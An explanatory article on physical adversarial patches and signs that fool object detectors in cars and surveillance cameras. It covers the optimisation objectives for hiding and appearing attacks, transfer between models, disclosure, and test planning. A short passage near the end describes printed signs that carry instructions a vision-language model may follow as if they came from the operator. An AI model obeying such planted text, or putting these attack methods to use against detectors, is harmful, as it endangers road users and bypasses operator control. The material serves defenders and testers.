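# Physical objects that fool object detectors, and how vendors disclose the failures

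## What an object detector does and what it means to fool one

An object detector is a trained model that finds certain kinds of objects in a digital image. It returns a list of boxes marking where the objects are, and gives each box a class (such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find road users and signs. Surveillance cameras, robots, weapon-screening equipment and fruit-packing lines also use them, and the fruit-packing lines provide some clear measurements of how such models err.

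Detectors make mistakes, and people can cause mistakes deliberately. A physical adversarial object is a real object that someone has made or altered to make a detector wrong about it or something nearby. The alteration is often an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to cause the error and placed over part of an object or scene. Computing a pattern that keeps working from many distances and angles is a separate problem. Such an object works by changing a few numbers, which are easiest to identify by following a single camera frame through the model.

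### From a frame to a list of boxes

The best-known family of detectors, YOLO, goes back to *You Only Look Once* by Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015). Their model lays a 7-by-7 grid over the image, and each cell of the grid puts forward two boxes, which makes 98 candidate boxes for every frame, whatever the frame contains. Most of them surround nothing of interest. Each box therefore carries a confidence value, which Redmon and colleagues define as the probability that the box holds an object, multiplied by how well the box fits. Their measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU): the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. The network also gives each cell a probability for every class, assuming that there is an object there. Multiplying these values gives the score of a box for one class:

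$$\Pr(\text{class}\mid\text{object})\times\Pr(\text{object})\times\text{IoU}=\Pr(\text{class})\times\text{IoU}$$

A stop sign can score low because the network finds little evidence of any object, finds little evidence of a stop sign in particular, or draws a box that fits badly. Later detectors compute the score differently. A score of 0.92 doesn't mean a 92 per cent chance of a sign in any of these detectors, unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes.

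The software then filters the boxes in two steps. A large object may span several cells and get several boxes, so a procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Next, the software discards every box whose score is below the confidence threshold, though some implementations apply the threshold first. The remaining boxes are the detector's output, and usually the only information the rest of the product receives.

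YOLO is a one-stage detector, meaning that it predicts boxes and classes in a single pass through the network. Two-stage detectors split this work between two modules. In *Faster R-CNN* by Ren, He and colleagues (2015), the first module takes a dense set of reference boxes, about 21,600 for a typical image, and scores each for "objectness", the likelihood that it contains any object rather than background. About 300 regions go on to the second module, which assigns the class and adjusts the box. The extra stage makes detection slower. Ren and colleagues reported 5 frames a second with a very deep network, while Redmon and colleagues reported 45 for YOLO. The extra stage also adds another way to miss an object, because a region that the first module rejects never reaches the classifier.

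Some newer detectors can skip non-maximum suppression, but they still use a score threshold. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, a paper from the company behind several recent YOLO versions, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need non-maximum suppression. Their own model can skip it because it learns to output one box per object. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) treat YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the newer transformer-based detectors alike as models that produce many scored boxes, most of which a threshold then removes.

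### What the threshold hides, and what lowering it costs

Suppose a car's detector gives a stop sign a score of 0.92, and its software discards any box that scores below 0.50. (These figures are invented.) Someone puts a sticker on the sign, and the score falls to 0.31. The model still produces a box around the sign, but the software discards it, so the sign doesn't appear in the output.

The obvious repair is to lower the threshold to 0.30. Here is the same frame, with every box that is left after the removal of duplicates:

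| What the box surrounds | Class given | Score | Result at 0.50 | Result at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | car | 0.88 | correct | correct |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | 0.64 | correct | correct |
| Round red advertisement | stop sign | 0.42 | discarded | false alarm |
| Reflection in a shop window | pedestrian | 0.36 | discarded | false alarm |
| Tree trunk | pedestrian | 0.33 | discarded | false alarm |
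| Stop sign with sticker | stop sign | 0.31 | miss | correct |

A miss is a real object that the detector fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of an object that isn't there. Lowering the threshold removes the one miss but adds three false alarms, and a car might brake for any of them. Because the sign has the lowest score in the table, any threshold low enough to report it also produces all three false alarms. The detector would also miss the sign again if someone made a sticker that lowered its score to 0.29.

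Testers measure this trade-off with two ratios. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. In the example, recall rises from two-thirds to 1, while precision falls from 1 to one-half.

The number of false detections at a low threshold depends heavily on the model. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the RT-DETR-L detector, at a threshold of 0.05, found 97 per cent of the apples but also made 5,061 false detections, for a precision of 0.22. A small YOLO model at the same threshold found almost the same number of apples (1,465 of 1,511) with 920 false detections. High thresholds cause more missed detections. The apple-sorting model in *CAppleNet* (2026) reached a precision of 0.96 at a threshold of 0.60, but its recall was down to 0.80, and at 0.70 it was 0.69.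 The developers chose 0.15, below their software's usual default of 0.25, partly because missing a landmark on an apple does more harm on a sorting line than detecting a spurious one. For a car that brakes by itself, both errors are serious, so the threshold is harder to choose.

Tuning cannot remove the problem, because the scores of true and false detections overlap. O'Shea-Wheller (2026) describes the overlap in *ByteTraX* as often substantial in all but the most tightly fitted models.

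### What the product does with the output

A missing box in one frame may not matter, because a camera may deliver 30 frames a second and many products link detections over time into tracks, one for each object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how driving systems usually do this. A filter predicts where each tracked object should be in the next frame. The software matches new boxes to these predictions, mostly by overlap, and corrects its estimate of each object's position and speed.

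The tracking software uses two counters to tolerate occasional detector errors. It starts a track only after an object has appeared in several consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after the object has been missing for much longer. With the settings that Jia and colleagues cite, a system running at 30 frames a second needs 6 frames (a fifth of a second) to start a track and 60 frames (two seconds) to drop one. If the car already had a track for the stop sign in the example, a single bad frame would not delete it. But if the sign scores 0.31 from the moment it comes into view, the software never starts a track for it.

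Some trackers also use low-scoring boxes. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps boxes that score below the threshold and tries to match them in a second round. If a low-scoring box lies where an existing track predicts an object, the tracker counts it as that object. It drops the low-scoring boxes that match no track. This recovers some missed objects without accepting every false alarm. But only a high-scoring box can start a track, so the method does little for an object that has always scored low.

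Planning software then uses the tracks to predict where things will go and picks a response, such as a dashboard symbol, an alert or braking. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, emphasizes that the model is one part of a larger system. If the model misreads a sign, radar may register crossing traffic, or a human driver may override the car, before the error leads to a crash. Some cars also store the signs they detect. A system-level failure is a wrong outcome of the whole product, such as never showing the driver a stop sign. Even many single-frame errors do not establish that the system failed.

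### Kinds of attack

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, as the sticker did. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) lists both alongside mis-categorisation attacks, in which the detector reports an object but gives it the wrong class. For example, it might label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

The threshold also matters to an attacker. As Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Seeing isn't Believing*, hiding an object requires pushing either the confidence of its box or the probability of its class below the threshold. An appearing attack has to push a score above it. Lowering the threshold therefore makes hiding harder and appearing easier. Figures from orchards don't reflect this effect, because nobody there is trying to fool the camera.

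An attacker can make a detector miss an object without altering the object itself, so finding a stop sign clean doesn't rule out an attack. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defences, considers patches over the object, close to it and far from it, and cites earlier attacks that worked from a distance.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the pattern with full knowledge of the model, including its structure and parameters. Outsiders seldom have that knowledge of a commercial product. In a transfer attack, they instead compute the pattern on a model they can access, called the surrogate, and use it on one they cannot inspect, often called a "black box". Success varies, and Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, measured how well patterns transferred between detectors, datasets and classes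 of object. Lohn says that information about something similar to the target is often enough to cause an error, but that forcing a particular error takes more. Keeping a product's model secret may also protect it less than a vendor hopes. Jocher and colleagues call YOLO the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors in industry, and their code and models are public, so an attacker's surrogate may be closely related to the target.

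### Deliberate evasion and ordinary error

Lohn uses "evasion" to mean giving a deployed model an input that someone crafted to exploit its weaknesses. Detectors also miss many objects when no one is attacking them. Zhang and colleagues show a pedestrian in a video whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as something blocks the camera's view, much like the scores of the invented stop sign. With a cut-off of 0.5, the pedestrian's track disappears.

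Weather and unfamiliar streets cause similar errors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors in conditions unlike their training data. In one, a variant of Faster R-CNN was tested on a different driving dataset from the one it was trained on, and most of its errors at its operating threshold were missed objects. In the other, researchers made the confidence scores more accurate on foggy street scenes, but fog still made the boxes less accurate. Both teams set their thresholds on familiar data and kept them in the new conditions, so neither can guarantee a miss rate there.

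Fog, a passing lorry or a sticker can each make a detector leave a stop sign out of its output. A log that keeps only the final detections omits the discarded box, and even a log that records the box's score of 0.31 doesn't show why the score was low. Repeated misses are some evidence of tampering, because a lorry moves on while an altered sign may go undetected by one car after another. But a dirty or faded sign may also be missed repeatedly, so a run of misses at one junction is a reason to inspect the sign, not proof of an attack. Finding the cause requires the stored image and the object itself, and preferably tests with and without the suspect marking. Intent is even harder to establish, because a patterned coat gives the detector the same pixels whether its wearer likes the pattern or wants to avoid a camera.

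False alarms raise the same difficulty. The round red advertisement in the table could be an advertisement, or somebody's appearing attack.

### Who is involved, and what they report

Different organizations often develop, sell and operate a detector. A component supplier develops the model, or a camera module that contains it. A product vendor builds it into a product and sells that to an operator, such as a bus fleet or a school with a weapon scanner at the door. One company can fill all three roles. Outside researchers, who work for neither the supplier nor the vendor, test detectors. Regulators set the rules for a product and may be able to demand information about it. Errors can also affect people who may never have heard of the product, such as a pedestrian at a junction. Below, "defender" means anyone who relies on a detector or must protect it.

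The supplier, the operator and the researcher each know only part of the problem. The supplier can retrain the model but may never see the street where it fails. The operator is on the spot, but a missed object produces nothing to notice. A researcher may understand a weakness thoroughly without knowing which products contain it. Zhao and colleagues wrote to the developers of every detector they had fooled, who were in the position of suppliers, and were still waiting for answers when they published. A letter to a model's developers does not automatically reach everyone who has built on it. YOLO, one of those detectors, was also used in the traffic-light module of Apollo, an open platform for self-driving cars.

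A flaw is a weakness in a detector or a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Disclosing a flaw means telling someone about it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, on agreed terms. An incident report records a harmful or potentially harmful event for an authority or a shared database. A researcher can disclose a flaw that has never hurt anyone. If a driver reports that a car ran a stop sign but doesn't know whether fog or a sticker was to blame, the incident is on file but the flaw remains unknown.

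Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually expect the vendor to patch it. Lohn compares flaws in machine-learning models to flaws in hardware, which are known to be hard to fix, and adds that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. A vendor that learns of such a flaw may not have a corrected model ready when the flaw is published, but it can warn its operators or change the system around the model.

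## How a physical object changes a detector's output

Retraining a detector and computing a pattern to fool it use the same mathematics. A detector contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model processes images in which people have marked the objects, and a loss function turns its mistakes into a single number, the loss. The training software then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

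An attacker with a copy of the model keeps its weights fixed and computes a gradient for a sticker's pixels instead, which shows how the stop sign's score would change if each pixel were slightly darker or redder. Software changes the pixels to lower the score, pastes the new sticker into the image, runs the detector again and repeats. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) started from random pixels and ended with a printed patch that hid people from a YOLO detector. The attacker doesn't need to know which features the detector uses to recognise a person, because the gradient gives the direction of each change. Adversarial training, a defence, alternates between computing these patterns and updating the model's weights, so that the model learns from patterns computed against it.

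### The hiding objective

Hiding a stop sign in one stored photograph takes very little. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, managed it with a tiny change to the picture, and said that this had no practical significance. A camera on a car sees the sign from a different distance in every frame. A physical pattern therefore has to lower the score over many views, and a printer has to be able to reproduce it. Papers write the objective in slightly different ways, but most versions come down to this:

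$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[\max_{b}\,s_b\big(x_v(p)\big)\Big]+\alpha\,L_{\text{print}}(p)+\beta\,L_{\text{smooth}}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $v$ is one view (a particular distance, angle, light level and amount of camera noise), and $V$ is the range of views the attacker cares about. The detector receives the image $x_v(p)$ and gives box $b$ a score $s_b$ for the class the attacker wants to hide.

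*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that hides a sign from the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 proposes five boxes in each of 361 grid cells, or 1,805 in all, and reports the sign if even one box scores above a threshold. Lowering the score of the best box may leave another in first place, so the attack software keeps lowering the highest score, whichever box has it, until it falls below the threshold.

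The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, here the average over views. Software estimates it by drawing a new batch of random views at every step. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea under the name "expectation over transformation". For a detector, the views also have to vary the sign's position in the frame because, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, a sign that moves across the image falls into different grid cells, and the detector then uses different weights.

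The second term penalises colours that a printer can't produce. For each pixel $p_i$ of the pattern, it takes the distance to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable colours, and adds up the distances:

$$L_{\text{print}}(p)=\sum_i\min_{c\in C}|p_i-c|$$

A screen can show colours that ink can't match, and a printer may shift the colours it can print. Without this term, the pattern might depend on a colour that doesn't print accurately.

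The smoothness term compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right. Calling those two differences $d_1$ and $d_2$, it adds up their combined size over the whole pattern:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(p)=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2}$$

The total variation term is low for broad patches of colour and high for speckle. Speckle works well in a digital image, but from a distance several printed dots fall on a single camera pixel and blur together. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much of the pattern's ability to hide an object the attacker gives up to make it printable and smooth. Thys and colleagues found theirs by trial and error. Many attacks also use a mask to keep the changes on the object's surface, since an attacker can repaint a sign but not the sky behind it.

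### Why the views matter

Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.50, and an attacker compares three designs from three distances. These are the sign's highest scores, all invented:

| Design | Near | Middle | Far | Mean | Views in which the sign is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 |

Design A, like a pattern computed on a single photograph, has a strong effect at one distance and none at the others. Design B never pushes the score very low, but the detector misses the sign in all three views. B does better under the objective because it has the lower mean.

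Design C has the lowest mean score, but the detector still finds its sign from far away, so a low mean doesn't guarantee that a design hides the sign. An attacker can instead count only the part of each score above the threshold, since the software discards a box whether it scores 0.45 or 0.05. By that measure B is again the best design, but only just. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.40, the detector reports B's sign in every view but still misses C's in two. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold therefore has a reason to push scores far below any likely value.

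Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a model from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance. This is one reason physical adversarial objects tend to look strange, while an altered digital image can look untouched.

### Which part of the score to attack

An attacker can target either part of a YOLO score, the objectness or the class probability. Thys and colleagues tried both by pasting patches onto people in a set of pedestrian photographs and counting how many of the previously detected people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4. A patch of random noise left 87 per cent of them detected, so covering part of the body explains only a little of the effect. A patch that lowered the class probability left 78 per cent detected, one that lowered the product of the two left 39 per cent, and one that lowered objectness alone left 26 per cent.

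Attacking the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, which lowered both values, came to look like a teddy bear to people and the detector. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to work less well on a model that had not been trained to recognize teddy bears. They also filmed a printed patch and judged it to work quite well, but they gave no count, so the percentages apply only to digital images.

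### The 2017 dispute over moving cars

Much of this method was developed during a debate about whether the attacks mattered outside a computer. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that the attacks posed little danger to self-driving cars. They reasoned that a pattern might hide a stop sign at one distance, but the car would detect the sign correctly from others, so a simple majority vote over the frames would identify it correctly.

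In one test, researchers computed patterns against YOLO on 100 photographs of stop signs, printed the altered signs on office paper, and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, the detector found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those with the most effective pattern. At a metre and a half, the figures were 28 and 27 per cent, so the pattern had almost no effect. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector's one notable mistake was labelling an altered sign as a sports ball for two frames.

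The half-metre result was less reassuring than the paper's title. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who had done much of the early work on adversarial examples, said in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self driving cars researchers are trying to hack* that the patterns "do clearly interfere" with the detector. His frequent co-author Nicolas Papernot added that a more sophisticated attacker would design a pattern to work from different angles. Lu and colleagues had computed each pattern from a single view, and they themselves asked whether anyone could make one that worked from most views.

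Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, showed a picture of a cat that a classifier took for a desktop computer. An ordinary adversarial version stopped fooling the classifier when he enlarged it by 0.2 per cent, but a version computed over random sizes, rotations and shifts kept fooling it. Athalye and colleagues later applied this method to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in only two.

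Two other projects developed the kinds of object an attacker might use. According to Thys and colleagues, Brown and colleagues used a separate patch instead of slight changes across a whole image, and computed it on many images so that it would not depend on any one of them. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier assign it a specific wrong class. This worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

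But a classifier only labels an image, so the sign has to be found first. In the sticker tests, the researchers cropped each frame to the sign before the classifier saw it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers argued that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to place its own boxes and never places them perfectly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector.

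By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had printed three altered stop signs and filmed them from a passing car. Faster R-CNN detected the most heavily altered sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. The ordinary sign was smaller, so it should have been harder to detect. The other two designs made little or no difference, and small stickers fooled the detector only occasionally.

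Eykholt and colleagues had more success with stickers in 2018. Their stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85 per cent of video frames in a laboratory and 63.5 per cent outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign hid it in 85.6 per cent of frames in the laboratory and 72.5 per cent outdoors. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a popular account of a sticker attack on YOLO, said the attack worked in "almost all the frames", which is more than these figures support.

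The July 2017 claim was correct for patterns computed for one view, but not for physical patterns in general. Part of the claim still holds, because the tests by Eykholt and colleagues covered distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres), and a detector that misses a sign in two-thirds of such frames still reports it in the rest. Whether a car then fails to stop also depends on the tracking and planning software.

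### Appearing attacks and generated signs

An appearing attack reverses the goal. The attacker picks a class, such as "stop sign", and raises its score at the place where the pattern is. A hiding attack has to hold down every candidate box that might report the object, but an appearing attack needs only one box to rise above the threshold $\tau$. In simplified form, the main part of the objective becomes:

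$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\tau-s(x_v(p))\big)^2\Big]$$

The bracket measures how far the score $s$ falls short of the threshold. It reaches zero once the detector reports the false sign, so raising the score further has no effect on it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a similar detection loss in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, averaged over several boxes around the pattern. The location matters because, when they let boxes elsewhere in the picture count, the software produced false signs in the background, and the success rate for stop signs in simulation was 19.2 per cent, compared with about 82 per cent for the standard method.

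An appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there, could produce a false stop sign by simply printing one, so it needs another term to keep the pattern from looking like a sign to people. Ma and colleagues use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description, to keep the pattern close to a description of something else, such as a painted ghost. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the inputs to a text-to-image generator instead of editing pixels directly. The generator turns random noise into a picture that fits a written prompt, and DiffSign changes the noise and part of the text input until the picture fools the detector. Because the generator has learned what pictures look like, the output resembles graffiti or a logo more than coloured static.

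Ma and colleagues printed the results as posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. They counted each video frame as a trial, and the detector reported the chosen sign in 83.3 per cent of them. False stop signs worked in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine but only 47.8 per cent at night, while false 5 km/h signs worked in more than 96 per cent in all lighting conditions. Because many frames show the same poster, these figures measure how consistently a few posters worked, not how often a new poster would work. The posters also fooled the sign displays of two production cars in 97 per cent of drives.

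It is less clear how inconspicuous the DiffSign images were. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for an ordinary sign. Forty-one per cent thought the image likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12 to 18 per cent for older methods whose patterns also didn't pass for real signs. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) proposes making alterations to real signs less noticeable by confining the patch to the sign's edge and giving it a natural texture. Its tests cover four sign-recognition networks and include printed samples seen from several distances and angles.

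### How a patch affects a box it barely touches

In most detectors, the score for a box around a stop sign depends on pixels outside the box as well as those inside it. Each layer of the network combines values from a small neighbourhood of the layer below, so after many layers a single value depends on a large area of the image. Lu and colleagues made this point about YOLO in October 2017. Each grid cell uses features computed from much of the image, and the calculation doesn't separate pixels inside the eventual box from those outside it.

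An object's surroundings usually help a detector identify it, because a pole and a kerb are evidence that the red shape between them is a stop sign. When Lu and colleagues cropped photographs of unaltered stop signs down to the signs themselves in the July study, YOLO's detection rate fell from 30 to 11 per cent. They inferred that the background had been helping, although cropping also changed how large the sign appeared to the detector.

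The same connections let a patch on the wall behind a sign lower the sign's score. The gradient may be smaller for the wall's pixels than for the sign's, but it isn't zero, and the software can combine many small effects into a large one. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes an extreme case, a patch by Liu and colleagues that could be placed anywhere in an image and make the detector miss every object in it. The patch reduced YOLO's mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that combines precision and recall across thresholds and classes, from 65.70 to 0.02 per cent.

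In a two-stage detector, a patch can also make the first module reject the region that contains the sign.

### Why some patterns transfer

The gradient that shapes a pattern comes from one particular model, but the pattern can also work on others, most likely because models trained on similar photographs learn similar features. For example, nearly any stop-sign detector will respond to red and to an octagonal outline, so a pattern that suppresses or imitates those features has a good chance of working against all such detectors. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one model's weights is unlikely to work on others.

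In 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry suggested that tiny changes fool a detector by adding up numerically through the layers of one network, while large visible changes work more like an ordinary pattern that the network recognises. In their tests, the slight alterations that had fooled Faster R-CNN in a single image did not fool YOLO, but the large ones fooled YOLO about half the time in digital images.

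Ma and colleagues pasted false stop signs into 1,000 scenes and ran eight detectors on them. The appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues, which adjusts pixels directly, succeeded in 98.6 per cent of scenes on the detector it was designed for, but in 0.5 to 20.4 per cent on the other seven. DiffSign, another attack, succeeded in 82.2 per cent of scenes on the detector it was designed for and in 42 to 100 per cent on the others.

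Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They generated false stop signs with one feature of the real sign missing, and showed them to a detector and to 100 people. Without the word "STOP", only 19 per cent of the images looked like stop signs to people, but the detector still reported one in 82 per cent. When the usual shape was missing instead, the detector reported a stop sign in 62 per cent. A false sign can therefore omit the word that people rely on and keep much of what the detector relies on, which other detectors probably use too. This fits the shared-features explanation but doesn't prove it, and Ma and colleagues say the reasons for their attack's transfer remain poorly understood.

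Transfer also depends on the setting, so a high success rate on a surrogate detector, or indoors, is a poor guide to what will happen on the street. The poster that Eykholt and colleagues computed on YOLO v2 hid the stop sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9 per cent of laboratory frames, about as often as from YOLO v2, but in only 40.2 per cent of outdoor frames. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

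An attacker can try to force a pattern towards shared features by computing it on several models at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, do this with a method called AdvAD. It minimises a weighted sum of the losses from several surrogates:

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{m}\alpha_m L_m(p)$$

Here $L_m$ is the attack's loss on surrogate $m$. The software adjusts the weights $\alpha_m$ as it goes, so that no single model dominates. The final version uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, which leaves SSD, a one-stage detector, as the only unseen model in the main tests. Zhu and colleagues also tried other pairs, though, and each pair leaves a different detector unseen. Their results on a standard set of everyday photographs, with a plain grey patch for comparison, give three tests of transfer:

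| Unseen detector | Surrogates | mAP with grey patch (%) | mAP with adversarial patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 56.89 | 32.08 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5, SSD | 46.95 | 33.87 |
| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN, SSD | 58.89 | 28.15 |

In all three cases, the patch impaired a model that was not used to design it far more than the grey patch did. For YOLOv5, leaving the model out of the design made little difference, since the patch computed partly on YOLOv5 only lowered the model's mAP to 23.61.

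AdvAD's advantage over simpler methods is smaller. On SSD, the best earlier patch in the comparison already lowered mAP to 37.47, and AdvAD lowered it about five points further. The adaptive weighting, which Zhu and colleagues present as a main contribution, accounts for almost none of that difference, because SSD's mAP was 32.18 without it. Removing the smoothness term had a larger effect on Faster R-CNN, raising its mAP from 29.27 to 37.81, but hardly changed SSD's.

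These figures are good evidence that the patches transfer between models, but they all come from digital images. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patches and photographed them on vehicles and people. They describe the success rates as high but give no number, so the evidence that the transfer survives printing is weak.

### Signs that work by being read

Vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, can also be attacked with written words, because they can read them. If a robot or a car uses such a model to describe a scene or choose an action, a sign in view can give an object a false name or contain an instruction that the model follows as though it came from the operator. An ordinary detector can only return boxes labeled from a fixed list of classes, and writing affects it only as a set of shapes, if at all.

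The attacker's goal has the same form as before, except that the probability of a chosen answer replaces the detection score. But the attacker can search over wordings instead of pixels, which requires no gradient, only a chance to try sentences on a similar model. The attacker also doesn't need to optimize for printability or smoothness, because lettering is already designed to be legible at a distance. Transfer between models may also be easier to explain, since any model that can read the language can read the same words. People can read them too, so a written attack is harder to pass off as decoration, although a bystander may not realize the message is meant for a machine.

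## Planning a physical test of a detector

Vendors, buyers and independent laboratories can all test whether a physical object fools a detector, but they have different access to the detector. A vendor can use the model itself to compute patterns and can inspect the boxes that the software discards. A buyer may see only what the finished product shows on its screen. Before printing a patch, each tester has to make the decisions that determine how the result can be interpreted.

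Two recent papers illustrate those decisions. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, filmed a pedestrian from a car approaching at about 7 km/h, once with a patch on A4 paper and once with a blank sheet. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, had volunteers wear a printed patch in front of a camera and ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. Both teams wanted to demonstrate an attack, which takes less evidence than showing that a product resists one, so a tester who wants to show resistance has to change several things about their methods.

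### The error that matters

"The patch fooled the detector" can mean several things. Cao and colleagues show pictures in which a patch broke the box around a pedestrian into several smaller boxes. Mean average precision fell almost to zero, although the detector still reported part of every person. They therefore count a person as hidden only if no reported box touches that person, and count an attack on an image as successful if at least one person in it is hidden.

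This measure is closer to what a driver cares about, but it has its own problems. A box around one pedestrian can overlap the person behind, who then counts as detected. A crowded image also gives the attacker more chances than an image of one person. The measure also assumes that a car would brake for a box around somebody's head, which the paper doesn't test.

A tester with a particular product in mind can be more specific. For a braking system, the error might be that the detector reports no box covering at least half of the pedestrian for half a second or more, while the car is between 40 and 10 metres away. (These figures are invented; the real ones depend on how the product tracks objects and brakes.)

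Appearing attacks need an equally exact rule. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) photographed printed patches in public places and counted a false detection only if its score was above 0.30 and its box overlapped the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. They ignored any box more than twice the size of the patch's own box, because otherwise, if a patch lay on a bench, a correct detection of the bench would count as a false detection caused by the patch.

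### What the attacker knows

A vendor can run a white-box attack on its own model, but an outside laboratory usually has to rely on a transfer attack, which can make the detector look safer than it is.

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) compared several patch attacks on photographs of road signs, using a Faster R-CNN detector hardened by adversarial training. Patches transferred from other models or from artificial signs succeeded on 2.7 to 7.0 per cent of the signs. White-box patches succeeded on 5.1 per cent when one patch was designed for a whole class of sign, and on 16 per cent when a patch was made for each sign. The detector and patch size were the same throughout, so a report that gives only one of these figures should state which attacker it assumes. If the product includes a defence, the test also needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence.

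### Digital, simulated and closed-course trials

Digital trials, in which software pastes a pattern into stored photographs, can be run by the thousand, but their results can be misleading. Hingun and colleagues compared two kinds. In the simple kind, they put a patch on an artificial sign and pasted the sign into a background. In the other, they added the patch to photographs of real signs, matching it to each sign's angle and lighting. They checked this second method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. A small patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 73.1 per cent of the artificial signs but only 39.2 per cent of the real ones. The simple test also poorly predicted which classes of sign were most vulnerable.

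Printing a patch lowers its success rate further. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN made that detector report the intended object in 50 per cent of images when Braunegg and colleagues inserted them digitally, but in only 17 per cent of photographs of the printed patches. Part of the fall is explained by size, since the printed patches usually filled less of the picture than the digital ones.

A fully simulated scene lets the tester control distance, weather and light, and lets another laboratory repeat the trial exactly, but it is less realistic. A closed course, meaning a track without public traffic, tests the real camera and lens with real paper in sunlight, but it is slow, and tests at any realistic speed must use a dummy as the pedestrian.

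The methods work best in sequence. Digital and simulated trials can cover hundreds of conditions to identify the few in which the detector does worst. Closed-course tests can then concentrate on those, but should also include a few conditions that looked safe, in case the simulation was wrong. The final figures should come only from new trials, because when a condition is picked for its bad result, chance probably accounts for some of that result.

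### Distance, angle, light and speed

The test conditions should match the product's intended use. Yan and colleagues placed the camera 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the volunteer and describe these as typical near, medium and far distances for surveillance. Those distances may suit a camera at a door, but a camera on a lamp post or a car has to detect people much farther away. Their angles of 30 degrees left, straight ahead and 30 degrees right are more useful, though they leave out people seen from the side or behind.

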